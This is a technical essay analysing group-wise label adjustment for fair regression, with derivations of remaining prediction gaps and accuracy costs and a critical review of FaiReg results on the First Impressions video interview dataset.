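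One compromise is to adjust only the combinations of attributes above a minimum size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) sets such a minimum when training fair models, and also monitors each attribute separately because gaps by gender or race can persist when some combinations are sparse. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) gives a way to check the remaining unfairness between combinations, by deriving probabilistic bounds on it from the unfairness on each attribute and the dependence between the attributes.

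Another compromise is to borrow information from larger groups. Livingston and Lewis (2009), in *Small-Sample Equating With Prior Information*, do this for exams taken by very few people, using results from other versions of the test. For labels, the analyst could estimate a group's mean as

w × (the group's own mean) + (1 − w) × (the mean expected from gender and race separately), with w = n / (n + k).

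Here k is the variance of labels within a group divided by the variance of the groups' true departures from the expected means. If those departures are typically 0.11 SDs, k is about 82. The weight w is then 0.5 for the Asian men and 0.98 for the Caucasian men. Estimates for small groups become more stable. But if annotators underrated Asian men in particular, about half of that extra gap would stay in the labels.

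## What group information still reaches the predictions through the features?

Predictions can depend on the group even when the adjusted labels don't, because the model predicts from features that may differ between groups. Suppose there are as many men as women, and a third of each group has an adjusted label, Y*, of 4, a third has 5 and a third has 6. The only feature, X, equals Y* for men and Y* + 1 for women. A model that minimises squared error predicts E[Y* | X], the average Y* of everyone with the same X.

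| X | Men's adjusted label | Women's adjusted label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | no women | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | no men | 6 | 6 |

The men's predictions average 4.67 and the women's 5.33, so two thirds of the one-point shift in the feature reaches the predictions, even though the two groups have identical labels.

Mohamed and Schuller write that a model can learn from the adjusted labels "without leaking information about the protected variable". Even if the labels carry no such information, the predictions may still pick it up through the features. The limitation they discuss concerns the label distributions, not the features. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* imposes a stronger condition because it transforms the features until they are independent of the group, so every function of them is independent of the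 group too.

### The prediction gap in a linear model

For linear regression with two groups, a short formula gives the prediction gap before and after the adjustment. It applies to a mean adjustment, which shifts each group's labels to the common mean without stretching them. Let S be 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and define four quantities:

- d is the difference between the groups' average features (A minus B).
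- b is the within-group slope, the change in the label per unit of the feature among people of the same group.
- G is the label gap.
- R² is the group recoverability, the share of the variance of S that a linear regression on the features explains.

With several features, d and b are lists, and d·b means multiplying them feature by feature and adding the results. The derivation has four steps.

1. Regress the label on the features and on S. The features receive the slopes b, and S receives some coefficient c. The fitted equation passes through both groups' averages, so G = d·b + c, which gives c = G − d·b. This is the part of the label gap that the features do not account for.
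2. Remove S from the inputs. Least squares then puts in its place the best linear estimate of S from the features, Ŝ. The predictions become a constant + b·X + cŜ.
3. Compare the average of Ŝ in the two groups. For a variable coded 0 and 1, the difference between these averages equals R².
4. Add up the two sources of the gap: d·b from the features and cR² from the estimate of S.

The prediction gap is therefore

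d·b + (G − d·b)R² = (1 − R²)·d·b + R²·G.

A mean adjustment sets G to zero. It leaves d and R² alone because it does not touch the features, and it leaves b alone because everyone in a group moves by the same amount. The gap after adjustment is

(1 − R²)·d·b.

Labour economists have long known an equivalent result. They often ask how much of a wage gap between two groups comes from differences in characteristics such as education. Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2009), in *Unexplained Gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder Decompositions*, proved that leaving group membership out of the regression multiplies the unexplained part of the gap by 1 − R². In the notation above, G minus the prediction gap equals (1 − R²)(G − d·b), which rearranges to the first formula. Their proof holds for any number of features and any sample, even if the true relationship is not linear. They do not consider adjusted labels, but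 setting G to zero in their formula gives the second formula.

Suppose there are two equally large groups and one feature with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Group A's average feature is one unit higher than the other group's (d = 1), the label rises by half a point per unit of the feature within each group (b = 0.5), and the label gap between the groups is one point (G = 1). The feature's total variance is 1 within the groups plus 0.25 between them, so R² = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

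| | Original labels | Mean-adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label gap, G | 1 | 0 |
| Part the feature does not account for, c | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope of the model without S | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prediction gap | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The adjustment removes R²·G, which is 0.2 here. This part of the gap exists because the feature also acts as a proxy for the group. The remaining 0.4 exists because the feature predicts the label within each group and group A has higher values of it on average.

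With a single feature, however, the adjustment doesn't change anyone's rank. Both slopes are positive, so a higher feature always gives a higher score, and an employer who invites the ten highest scorers would invite the same ten people. The correlation between predictions and group also stays at √0.2, or about 0.45, because the gap and the overall spread of the predictions shrink by the same factor. The smaller gap matters here only to someone who uses the scores themselves rather than the ranking, for instance with a fixed cut-off. The ranking can change only when the model has several features, because their relative weights can then change.

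The formula also extends to flexible models if both groups share the same curve relating features to labels, apart from a constant. It then uses the difference between the groups' averages of that shared curve in place of d·b, and the share of the variance of S that the best possible predictor explains in place of R². In the opening example, X identifies the group for a third of the people and gives no information about it for the rest, so the share is 1/3 and the gap is (1 − 1/3) × 1 = 0.67, as in the table. A flexible model usually recovers the group better than a linear one, which brings the prediction gap closer to G before the adjustment and closer to zero after it.

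### Proxies keep working after the adjustment

In the example, the adjustment changed the coefficient c from 0.5 to −0.5. People in group A originally scored half a point more than people in group B with the same feature. They now score half a point less, because the two groups have the same average label even though group A has a higher average feature. Group membership therefore still helps to predict the label once the feature is known, and a model can still gain accuracy from proxies for it.

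For example, suppose the first feature is work experience and group A is men, and we add a second feature, hair length, that is unrelated to the label within either group. Men's hair is one unit shorter on average. Within each group, hair length also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to experience. The two features together give R² = 1/3.

| Labels | Weight on experience | Weight on hair length | Prediction gap | Correlation with group |
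|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Mean-adjusted | 0.42 | +0.08 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The model trained on the original labels gives people with longer hair lower scores, while the model trained on the adjusted labels gives them higher scores. If two women have the same experience but one has hair two units shorter, the second model scores her 0.17 lower. If the label gap had been 0.5, exactly the amount explained by men's extra experience, the model trained on the original labels would have given hair length no weight, and the adjustment would have introduced this irrelevant feature into the predictions.

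The example adapts a simulation by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* They studied classifiers that use the protected attribute in training but not in decisions, as models trained on adjusted labels also do. In their simulated hiring data, women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11, and past employers had considered only experience. A classifier trained for parity came close to equal hiring rates by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men.

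Lipton and colleagues also warn that such methods create a perverse incentive to add inputs that predict the group but not the outcome, since these inputs improve the methods' performance. The linear formula creates the same incentive. Adding hair length raised R² from 0.2 to 0.33 and lowered the gap after adjustment from 0.40 to 0.33, though it added no information about who would do the job well.

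### From unrelated features to group membership as an input

The size of the remaining gap depends on the difference between the groups' average features. The next table varies this difference and keeps one feature, equal groups, b = 0.5 and G = 1.

| Difference in features, d | R² | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
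| 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.19 |

If the features are unrelated to the group, the predictions have no gap between groups to remove. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) point out in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* that every function of the features then satisfies demographic parity, including the most accurate one. The annotators may still have favoured one group, but the model cannot reproduce that preference from the features.

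At the other extreme, the features identify the group completely and R² is 1. The model reproduces the whole label gap before the labels are adjusted and none of it afterwards. Label adjustment therefore closes the mean gap best where proxies are strongest, which is also where deleting the protected attribute achieves least. The remaining gap is largest between the two extremes, where the groups' features differ enough to affect the predictions but overlap too much for the model to separate the groups.

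Using S as an input also makes R² equal to 1, so the mean gap disappears. In the first example, the model then gives the feature its within-group slope of 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from everyone in group A, which exactly offsets that group's higher average feature. On the training data this works with any number of features, because least squares makes the errors average zero in each group. Sampling error will leave a small gap on new data. A drawback is that the model gives people with identical features different predictions depending on their group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. But Lipton and colleagues argue that a model able to reconstruct the group perfectly from other inputs should face at least as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group openly.

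Group sizes also matter. A small group contributes little to the variance of the features, so a linear regression predicts membership in it less well. If group A made up only 10% of the data in the first example, R² would fall from 0.2 to 0.08, and the gap after adjustment would be 0.46 instead of 0.40. The weights in FaiRegH make both groups count equally and bring R² back to 0.2, so they help close the mean gap as well as balance the errors. This benefit follows from the formula, though Mohamed and Schuller do not derive it.

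### Regularisation and rescaling

The calculations so far assume ordinary least squares. Many models use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients meant to keep the model from fitting noise. Ridge regression, for example, adds a multiple λ of the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error. With one feature, this shrinks the gaps before and after the adjustment by the same factor. For λ = 0.5, the gaps of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.43 and 0.29. The spread of the predictions shrinks by the same factor, so their correlation with the group does not change.

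With several inputs, regularisation can leave a prediction gap that the adjustment would otherwise have removed. For example, when a model using both the feature and S is fitted to the mean-adjusted labels without a penalty, its coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, and the prediction gap is zero. With λ = 0.5, they become 0.3 and −0.1. The penalty shrinks the correction for group membership more than it shrinks the feature's slope, leaving a gap of 0.2. An analyst could avoid this by exempting the coefficient on S from the penalty, but if the model spreads the correction over many weak proxies, there is no single coefficient to exempt.

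For the interview data, Mohamed and Schuller extracted about 81,000 measurements from each recording's face, scene and sound, and trained linear models with a penalty of this kind. The setting that controls the penalty, C, was usually near 0.001, and smaller values mean more shrinkage. Faces and voices probably reveal gender well, but the penalty limits how fully the models can use that information to offset other differences. The formula is only a rough guide to their final predictions, because they combined the linear models with a random forest, an average of many decision trees.

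FaiReg also rescales the variance of the labels. This usually makes the remaining gap slightly larger, because the within-group slopes are scaled by the same factor as the labels. If the labels in the first example have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, their overall standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12. Adjusting both the mean and the variance then leaves a gap of 0.45, compared with 0.40 after adjusting only the mean. Setting the common standard deviation to the average of the group standard deviations avoids the increase in this example.

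The increase can be larger when the groups' spreads differ. In the earlier example, the method stretched the labels by 3% in the group with an SD of 10 and by 29% in the group with an SD of 8. If the groups are equally large and the feature has the same spread and slope in both, the remaining gap grows by the average of the two, 16%. This increase can't be dismissed as a change of units, because the organisation will read the scores on the common scale.

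### Differences in spread

Even with equal averages, the predictions can be more spread out in one group than in the other. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, separate the two problems. They measure unfairness by how far the groups' predictions lie from a common distribution, using squared Wasserstein distance, the average squared amount by which one must move the scores to turn one distribution into another. For linear models whose features follow a normal distribution within each group, they prove that

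unfairness = variance of the group means + variance of the group SDs.

With two groups of equal size, the first term is the square of half the prediction gap, and the second is the square of half the difference between the SDs. In the first example both groups have the same SD, so the second term is zero. The first term falls from 0.09 to 0.04 after the mean adjustment.

The second term can be positive even though FaiReg gives the labels the same variance in every group, because the features may predict more of that variance in one group than in another. Suppose the adjusted labels have mean 0 and SD 1 in both groups, and the features reveal the group. Suppose also that the features explain 64% of the label variance in group A but only 16% in group B, perhaps because the software measures some faces less reliably. The best predictions then have SDs of 0.8 and 0.4. They average zero in both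 groups, but if they are normally distributed within each group, 16% of group A and 2.3% of group B score above 0.8. Tierny and colleagues' measure of unfairness is 0.04 here, the same as for a mean gap of 0.4 with equal spreads.

A linear model that cannot identify the group applies the same weights to everyone, so the spread of its predictions depends on the spread of the features, not on how well they predict. If noisy measurements make a feature more variable in group B, the predictions also vary more in group B. Chzhen and Schreuder consider normally distributed features whose variance is twice as large in one group as in the other. Any linear model's predictions then have a standard deviation √2 times as large in that group, unless the model gives everyone the same score, so no adjustment of the training labels can produce a useful linear model with full demographic parity.

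Chzhen and Schreuder construct a nonlinear rule that reaches parity without using the group as an input. The rule works out which group each person's features are more typical of, then scores the person by rank among people who resemble that group. They advise against using it because it has to "guess" the protected attribute and treats people who are atypical of their own group as members of the other, like the short-haired women in the hiring example.

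In real data, features seem able to carry most of the difference between groups. Tierny and colleagues compared several linear models on three datasets, predicting violent crime in US communities, law students' grades and the blood pressure of intensive-care patients. The table gives the largest difference between any two groups in the share of cases below a given score, where 0 means the groups have identical distributions.

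| Dataset | Group used as an input | Group left out | Within-group slopes, one constant for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law students | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Intensive care | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The model in the last column keeps the slopes b and replaces the groups' separate constants with their average, so its mean gap is d·b. On the crime and intensive-care data, it is hardly fairer than a model that leaves the group out. A mean adjustment of the labels would reduce the mean gap to a fraction 1 − R² of d·b. The size of that reduction depends on how well the remaining features predict the group, which these results do not measure.

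### A known error in other fields

Researchers in several fields have made the same adjustment, to the outcome but not the features, for a different purpose and later recognised it as a mistake. In finance, researchers often "industry-adjust" an outcome such as a firm's profitability by subtracting the industry average, then regress the result on the firm's characteristics. Gormley and Matsa show in *Common errors* that this produces inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data there is. They recommend fixed effects, which give each industry its own constant in the regression. This amounts to subtracting the group averages from both the outcome and the characteristics.

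In the first example, the true within-group slope is 0.5, but regressing the mean-adjusted labels on the unadjusted feature gives 0.4, which is too small by the fraction R². Subtracting the group averages from the feature as well gives 0.5 again. With several features, the estimated slope can also be too large, or be nonzero for a feature that has no effect, as happened with hair length.

*Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* (Chen, Hribar and Melessa, 2018) examines a more general version of the procedure used in accounting research. Researchers regress an outcome on one set of variables, then use the residual, the part those variables leave unexplained, as the outcome in a second regression. Studies of abnormal investment and of discretionary accruals (accounting entries that leave room for managers' judgement) commonly work this way. Chen and colleagues found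 that the usual way of doing this biases both the coefficients and their standard errors.

Geneticists face this problem when they test whether a genetic variant affects a trait after removing the influence of other variables (covariates). If the covariates explain half the variance of the variant, adjusting only the trait halves the estimated genetic effect. *DeepNull models non-linear covariate effects to improve phenotypic prediction and association power* introduces a method that uses a neural network to predict the trait from the covariates. The method keeps the covariates in the final regression because the network captures their association with the trait but not with the variant.

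These researchers want to know the slope, so they treat any shrinkage as an error, but an analyst who wants a smaller prediction gap can find some of it useful. In the first example, a model with the correct within-group slope would have a gap of 0.5, and the shrunken slope reduces it to 0.4. Subtracting the group averages from the features as well would close the gap entirely, but the analyst would have to do the same for every new person, which requires knowing each person's group.

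## How well did the method work on video interview scores?

Mohamed and Schuller tested FaiReg on First Impressions, a public dataset of 10,000 video clips for training models that judge personality from faces and voices. Each clip shows one person talking to the camera for about 15 seconds. It has six labels between 0 and 1, five for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one for how strongly the person deserves a job interview. All six are based on strangers' impressions, not on personality tests or the outcomes of real applications.

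### From crowd votes to scores

The annotators, hired through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, watched two clips and chose the person who seemed friendlier, say, or more suitable for an interview. They did not rate anyone on a numerical scale. *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, by Jacques Junior, Lapedriza and colleagues, reports that the annotators compared about 345,000 pairs, with one annotator per pair, and could answer "don't know". This left about 65 usable interview comparisons per clip.

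The dataset's creators turned these votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives each clip a strength, a for the first clip in a pair and b for the second, and assumes that the first wins with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The fitted strengths are the ones that best explain all the votes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Jacques Junior and colleagues found smaller group differences in the original votes than in the scores. The table shows how often each group won the vote and how often it had the higher score in the same pairs. The score columns do not add up to 100% because some pairs had tied scores.

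| Comparison | Votes won (%) | Higher score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, women / men | 55.3 / 44.7 | 61.6 / 36.7 |
| Interview, women / men | 51.8 / 48.2 | 53.6 / 44.7 |
| Interview, Caucasians / African-Americans | 53.0 / 47.0 | 56.8 / 41.4 |

They warn that converting votes to scores may magnify bias. But such percentages would grow even if the model described the votes perfectly, because a single vote is noisy and a fitted score averages over many. For example, if every woman were slightly stronger than every man, women might win 55% of the votes but have the higher score in every pair.

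Crowd workers also judged each speaker's gender and race from the video, so these are perceived attributes. Women appear in 4,350 of the 8,000 training clips. Of the 2,000 test clips, 1,728 show Caucasian speakers, 224 African-American speakers and 48 Asian speakers.

The group differences in the training labels are mostly small. Being female correlates with extraversion at 0.21, openness at 0.17 and the interview score at 0.07. Being African-American correlates with the interview score at −0.07. Gender therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in extraversion, while gender and race each account for about 0.5% of the variance in the interview score.

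### Four methods and three choices of protected attribute

The unadjusted system follows an earlier entry in a competition on the same dataset. It has two linear models, one that uses the speaker's face and one that uses the scene and the sound, and a random forest combines their predictions.

Mohamed and Schuller compared this system with four methods: FaiReg, FaiRegH, reweighting by group size and adversarial learning. They applied each method to gender, to race and to the six combinations of the two, which makes 12 versions.

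Adversarial learning changes the features instead of the labels. A small neural network converts the inputs into a new set of features. A second network predicts the scores from these features, and a third predicts the speaker's group from them. The first network is trained to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate. If this works, the new features are useful for predicting the scores but contain little information about the group.

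Yan, Huang and Soleymani had already tried reweighting and adversarial learning on First Impressions in *Mitigating Biases in Multimodal Personality Assessment* (2020). According to Jacques Junior and colleagues, that work showed that different kinds of input, such as faces and voices, had different biases, and that combining them introduced more. Mohamed and Schuller reject the reweighting and argue that the adversarial models were barely more accurate than guessing the same score every time. They also object that Yan and colleagues measured unfairness by comparing the group information in the predictions with that in the labels, which treats the labels as an unbiased standard.

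### How much of the gender difference disappeared?

Protecting gender with FaiReg removed most of the correlation between gender and the predicted scores. The table gives correlations with being female in the test clips.

| Score | Labels | Unadjusted model | FaiReg, gender protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Openness | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
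| Interview | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

For extraversion, the unadjusted model scored women about 0.52 standard deviations (SDs) above men on average, and FaiReg reduced this gap to about 0.12. Chance would move a correlation by only about 0.02 in a sample of 2,000 independent clips, so the reductions for extraversion and openness are much too large to be due to chance. FaiReg must also have changed who ranks above whom, because merely shrinking everyone's scores towards the average would have left the correlations unchanged.

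The sign for neuroticism probably changes because of how the trait was coded. Jacques Junior and colleagues note that the dataset records emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. The label figures seem to have been reversed to represent neuroticism, while the prediction figures still represent stability.

Mohamed and Schuller report that FaiRegH and FaiReg gave very similar correlations. Reweighting and adversarial learning gave correlations close to those of the unadjusted model.

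### How much of the racial difference disappeared?

The method was less effective for race. In the unadjusted model, the correlations between being African-American and the six predicted scores ranged from −0.12 to −0.15. With race protected, they ranged from −0.05 to −0.07. For the interview score, this means the average gap between African-American speakers and everyone else fell from about 0.41 to 0.19 standard deviations.

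Mohamed and Schuller mark a correlation as significant only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. With 2,000 clips, that requires a correlation of about 0.074, so none of the remaining race correlations qualify. If the clips were independent, all of these correlations would pass the more common 5% threshold, about 0.044. The evidence therefore supports a reduction of roughly half, while the paper describes a near-total elimination of "major information leaks".

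One possible explanation is that the features reveal race less completely than gender, though the paper does not test this. The model would then be less able to offset other differences between racial groups, especially because only 11% of the training clips show African-American speakers.

With only gender protected, the correlations with being African-American ranged from −0.13 to −0.17, slightly worse than before the adjustment.

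### What mutual information adds

The next table shows the published estimates of mutual information, averaged over the six scores, in thousandths of a nat. A score that fully revealed a person's gender would measure about 690. For the four methods, each column shows information about the attribute that the method was protecting.

| | Information about gender | Information about race |
|---|---|---|
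| Labels | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| Unadjusted model | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| FaiReg | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| FaiRegH | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reweighting | 21.8 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial learning | 26.8 | 12.7 |

FaiReg removed about 91% of the unadjusted model's information about gender and 63% of its information about race. With both attributes protected at once, the averages were 3.8 and 4.3.

Judged by mutual information, FaiRegH appears much better than FaiReg for race. Mohamed and Schuller attribute this to the very unequal numbers of clips, which is plausible, but the estimates are too noisy to establish it. For weak relationships between normally distributed scores and a group, mutual information is about half the squared correlation. The unadjusted interview score's correlation of 0.09 with gender therefore implies about 4 thousandths of a nat, but the published estimate is 31 thousandths. The unadjusted neuroticism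 score's correlation of 0.11 implies about 6 thousandths, but the estimate is 0. Errors of this size could easily produce the difference between FaiReg and FaiRegH, and the correlations, which are more stable, hardly differ between the two methods.

The unadjusted predictions contain nearly twice as much group information as the labels. Mohamed and Schuller interpret this as an unfair advantage that the model exploited. However, it could also arise because predictions vary less than labels. Labels include individual quirks that no model can predict, so a group gap of the same size is larger relative to the spread of the predictions.

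A rough calculation supports this second explanation. If errors are approximately normal, the model's average accuracy implies that the standard deviation of its predictions is about 0.7 times that of the labels. The gender gap in predicted extraversion is then about four fifths of the gap in the labels, even though the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.26. The same is true of the interview score, but for openness the gap is slightly larger in the predictions than in the labels.

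### A reversed sign in the race figures

In the February 2022 version of the paper, the correlations between race and the true labels have opposite signs in two tables. In the training clips, African-American speakers have lower interview scores than others (−0.07) and Caucasian speakers have higher ones (0.05). In the test clips, the reported correlations are 0.09 for African-Americans and −0.11 for Caucasians. If the test figures were right, the unadjusted model's predictions would have reversed the racial gap in the test labels.

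A short check, which is not in the paper, points to a simpler explanation. Every speaker belongs to exactly one of the three racial groups, so the groups' deviations from the overall average must cancel out. This means that the three correlations, each multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's share of the clips, must add up to zero. For the interview score, the reported values for Asian, Caucasian and African-American speakers give

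0.03 × 0.153 − 0.11 × 0.343 + 0.09 × 0.315 = −0.0047.

Rounding can explain a deviation of at most 0.0041. All six scores fail the check, some narrowly. Swapping the Caucasian and African-American rows brings the sum for the interview score to 0.0008, and all six scores then pass. The signs also then agree with the training labels and with the comparisons by Jacques Junior and colleagues, in which Caucasians more often had the higher score.

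The two rows were therefore almost certainly switched. The rows for the predictions pass the same check without correction, so the error does not affect the results for FaiReg. After correction, the correlation between the interview score and being African-American is −0.11 in the test labels, close to the unadjusted model's −0.13.

### What happened to accuracy?

Mohamed and Schuller define accuracy as 100% minus the average absolute error against the original labels, so an average error of 0.083 on the 0–1 scale counts as 91.7%. This makes every model look accurate. Predicting the average training score for everyone already gives 88.15%. The unadjusted model reaches 91.71%, so the features add only about 3.6 percentage points.

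The next table gives the overall accuracy of each version, calculated from the published figures for men and women.

| Method | Gender protected (%) | Race protected (%) | Both protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaiReg | 91.70 | 91.42 | 91.41 |
| FaiRegH | 91.52 | 91.31 | 91.11 |
| Reweighting | 91.53 | 91.64 | 91.45 |
| Adversarial learning | 91.41 | 91.41 | 91.40 |

Protecting gender with FaiReg barely reduced accuracy. Protecting race reduced it by 0.29 points, or about 8% of the model's advantage over the constant guess. Accuracy for Caucasian speakers fell from 91.70% to 91.37%, a loss of about 9% of the advantage. Protecting both attributes with FaiRegH reduced accuracy the most, by about 17% of the advantage. In that version, one clip of an Asian man counts as much in training as 44 clips of Caucasian women, so a few recordings strongly influence the model.

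Protecting race lowered performance more than protecting gender did, which is odd because protecting race changes the labels less. Calculated from the training correlations, the average squared change from moving the group averages together is about 1.5% of the label variance for gender and 0.6% for race. The labels of Caucasian speakers move by only about 0.02 SDs, since Caucasians make up 86% of the training data and largely determine the overall average. Mohamed and Schuller do not explain the larger loss. They tuned each version separately and report one final result for each, so some of the 0.29 points may come from differences in tuning rather than the adjustment.

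The results for adversarial learning also conflict with the paper's text. Mohamed and Schuller describe its models as either very inaccurate or very unfair, and say they resemble the near-constant predictions in the 2020 study. Yet the final adversarial models reach about 91.4%, the same as FaiReg and more than FaiRegH when those two methods protect race.

The description may refer to the separate face and scene models, whose results the paper plots for many of the settings tried during tuning. A random forest can rescale predictions that fall in too narrow a range, so the combined model could be accurate even if the separate models were not. In the final results, the main weakness of adversarial learning was that it left the group differences in place, not inaccuracy.

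### Did the groups receive equally accurate scores?

Equal accuracy improved slightly for gender but worsened for race. With gender protected, the accuracy gap between women and men fell from 0.24 points to 0.21 under FaiReg and 0.17 under FaiRegH. The average accuracy gap reported for race rose from 0.61 points in the unadjusted model to 0.85 under FaiReg with race protected, and to 1.02 with both gender and race protected.

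The increase is partly an artefact of how the average was calculated. Recalculating it from the individual gaps shows that it is a signed average of the three comparisons between racial groups, so negative gaps partly cancel positive ones. The unadjusted model was 0.12 points less accurate for African-Americans than for Caucasians, which lowered its average. If the signs are ignored, the average gap still rises, from 0.69 to 0.85 and then to 1.02.

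Most of this gap comes from the Asian speakers, for whom the model was most accurate despite their small number. With both attributes protected, accuracy rose from 92.62% to 92.88% for Asian speakers and fell from 91.70% to 91.35% for Caucasian speakers. But the Asian figure is based on 48 clips. If errors are approximately normal, its standard error for a single score is about 0.8 points, almost as large as the original gap of 0.92 points between Asian and Caucasian speakers. Averaging over six related scores reduces the uncertainty somewhat, and the changes between models are more reliable than the gaps because every model scored the same clips. Even so, 48 clips are too few to show that FaiReg makes accuracy less equal in general.

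### Would the results hold for new people?

The test may be too easy because the same person can appear in both the training and test clips. The 10,000 clips in First Impressions come from little more than 3,000 videos. *Unsupervised Multimodal Learning*, a study of personality prediction, points out that the original split does not keep speakers separate, and proposes a new one. Mohamed and Schuller kept speakers apart while tuning their models but used the original test set for the final results.

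This overlap could make the method look fairer as well as more accurate. A model that recognises a speaker from training can partly reproduce that person's adjusted label, and the adjusted labels have no gap between groups. For a new speaker, it must rely on more general patterns in the features, which may differ between groups. Testing the same models only on new speakers would show how large this effect is. Repeated speakers also make the 2,000 test clips weaker evidence than 2,000 clips of different people would be.

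Adjusting for gender and race leaves other patterns in the labels. Jacques Junior and colleagues found that annotators tended to favour people whom software rated as more attractive. Annotators also tended to prefer the older of two men but the younger of two women. Equalising the average for women and men removes neither pattern. Jacques Junior and colleagues consider systems trained on such impressions unsuitable for decisions about people's opportunities, including job interviews.

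All the published results for FaiReg come from this one dataset, and its six labels describe the same clips, so they are not independent tests. No one appears to have published an independent replication. The bibliographic database dblp lists Mohamed and Schuller's paper as a 2022 preprint, and it is not among the refereed journal papers from 2022 to 2025 that Schuller (2025) lists in *Publications*.

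Later research on the same videos has taken other approaches. *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* (2024) uses a form of adversarial learning and reports a gain of up to 0.17 in the correlation between predictions and labels on First Impressions. The improvement in equal accuracy that it highlights was on a different dataset, from the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation.

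## What does it cost in accuracy?

The effect on accuracy depends on which labels the predictions are compared with. Group-wise standardisation can never make the best possible model more accurate on the recorded labels, because the model is then trained to predict different numbers. It can raise or lower accuracy on the true labels, which the analyst usually cannot see, depending on how much of the gap between the groups' labels is bias.

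### Error against the recorded labels

Under squared error, the best model predicts E[Y | X], the average recorded label at each X, while a model trained on adjusted labels predicts E[Y* | X]. Errors around E[Y | X] average zero at every X, so the cross term vanishes when one expands the square, and the error grows by

extra error = E[(E[Y* − Y | X])²].

Only the part of the adjustment that the features can predict reduces accuracy. If the features carry no information about the group or the labels, the upward and downward adjustments cancel at every X and accuracy does not change.

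For a mean adjustment with two groups, the cost has a simple form. Let G be the label gap and q group A's share of the data. The adjustment moves group A down by (1 − q)G and the other group up by qG. With S equal to 1 in group A and 0 elsewhere, this means Y* − Y = −G(S − q). The variance of S is q(1 − q), and a linear regression on the features explains a share R² of it. For a linear model, therefore,

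extra error = G² × q(1 − q) × R².

In the earlier example with equal-sized groups, G = 1 and R² = 0.2, the extra error is 0.05. The next table varies the difference between the groups' average features, as before, and assumes that labels have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 within each group. Giving everyone the same score would produce an error of 1.25.

| Difference in features, d | R² | Error with original labels | Error with mean-adjusted labels | Extra error |
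|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.24 |

The accuracy loss is greatest where the features reveal the group, which is also where the adjustment reduces the prediction gap most. The adjustment lowers the gap by R²G, so the accuracy loss per unit of reduction is q(1 − q)G, however strong the proxies are.

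Dividing the formula by the variance of the labels gives the loss in accuracy as a share of that variance, r²R², where r is the correlation between label and group. Gender accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance in the interview scores, so a mean adjustment for gender could reduce a linear model's accuracy by no more than that share. This is consistent with the negligible loss that Mohamed and Schuller measured.

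The average error can rise only slightly while the error for a small group rises a lot. Suppose group A makes up 10% of the data and the features reveal the group. Group A's predictions then move by 0.9 and the other group's by 0.1, so the error rises by 0.81 in group A and by 0.01 in the other group. The average increase is only 0.09.

FaiReg's rescaling of the spread also changes how much accuracy is lost. In the example with R² = 0.2, it lowers the extra error from 0.05 to 0.03, because widening the spread restores some of the prediction gap.

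### Error against the true labels

Suppose that bias shifts every label in a group by the same amount, and that the true labels have a gap of H. The recorded labels then overstate the gap by G − H, and the adjusted labels understate it by H. The same derivation gives the extra error against the true labels for both models:

- trained on the recorded labels: (G − H)² × q(1 − q) × R²
- trained on the mean-adjusted labels: H² × q(1 − q) × R².

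The adjustment therefore improves accuracy if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap. The table shows three cases for the example with G = 1 and R² = 0.2. The last two columns give the average prediction minus the average true label in group A. The other group has the same figures with the opposite sign.

| Share of the gap that is bias | Extra error, recorded labels | Extra error, adjusted labels | Group A's average error, recorded labels | Group A's average error, adjusted labels |
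|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Half | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| All | 0.05 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

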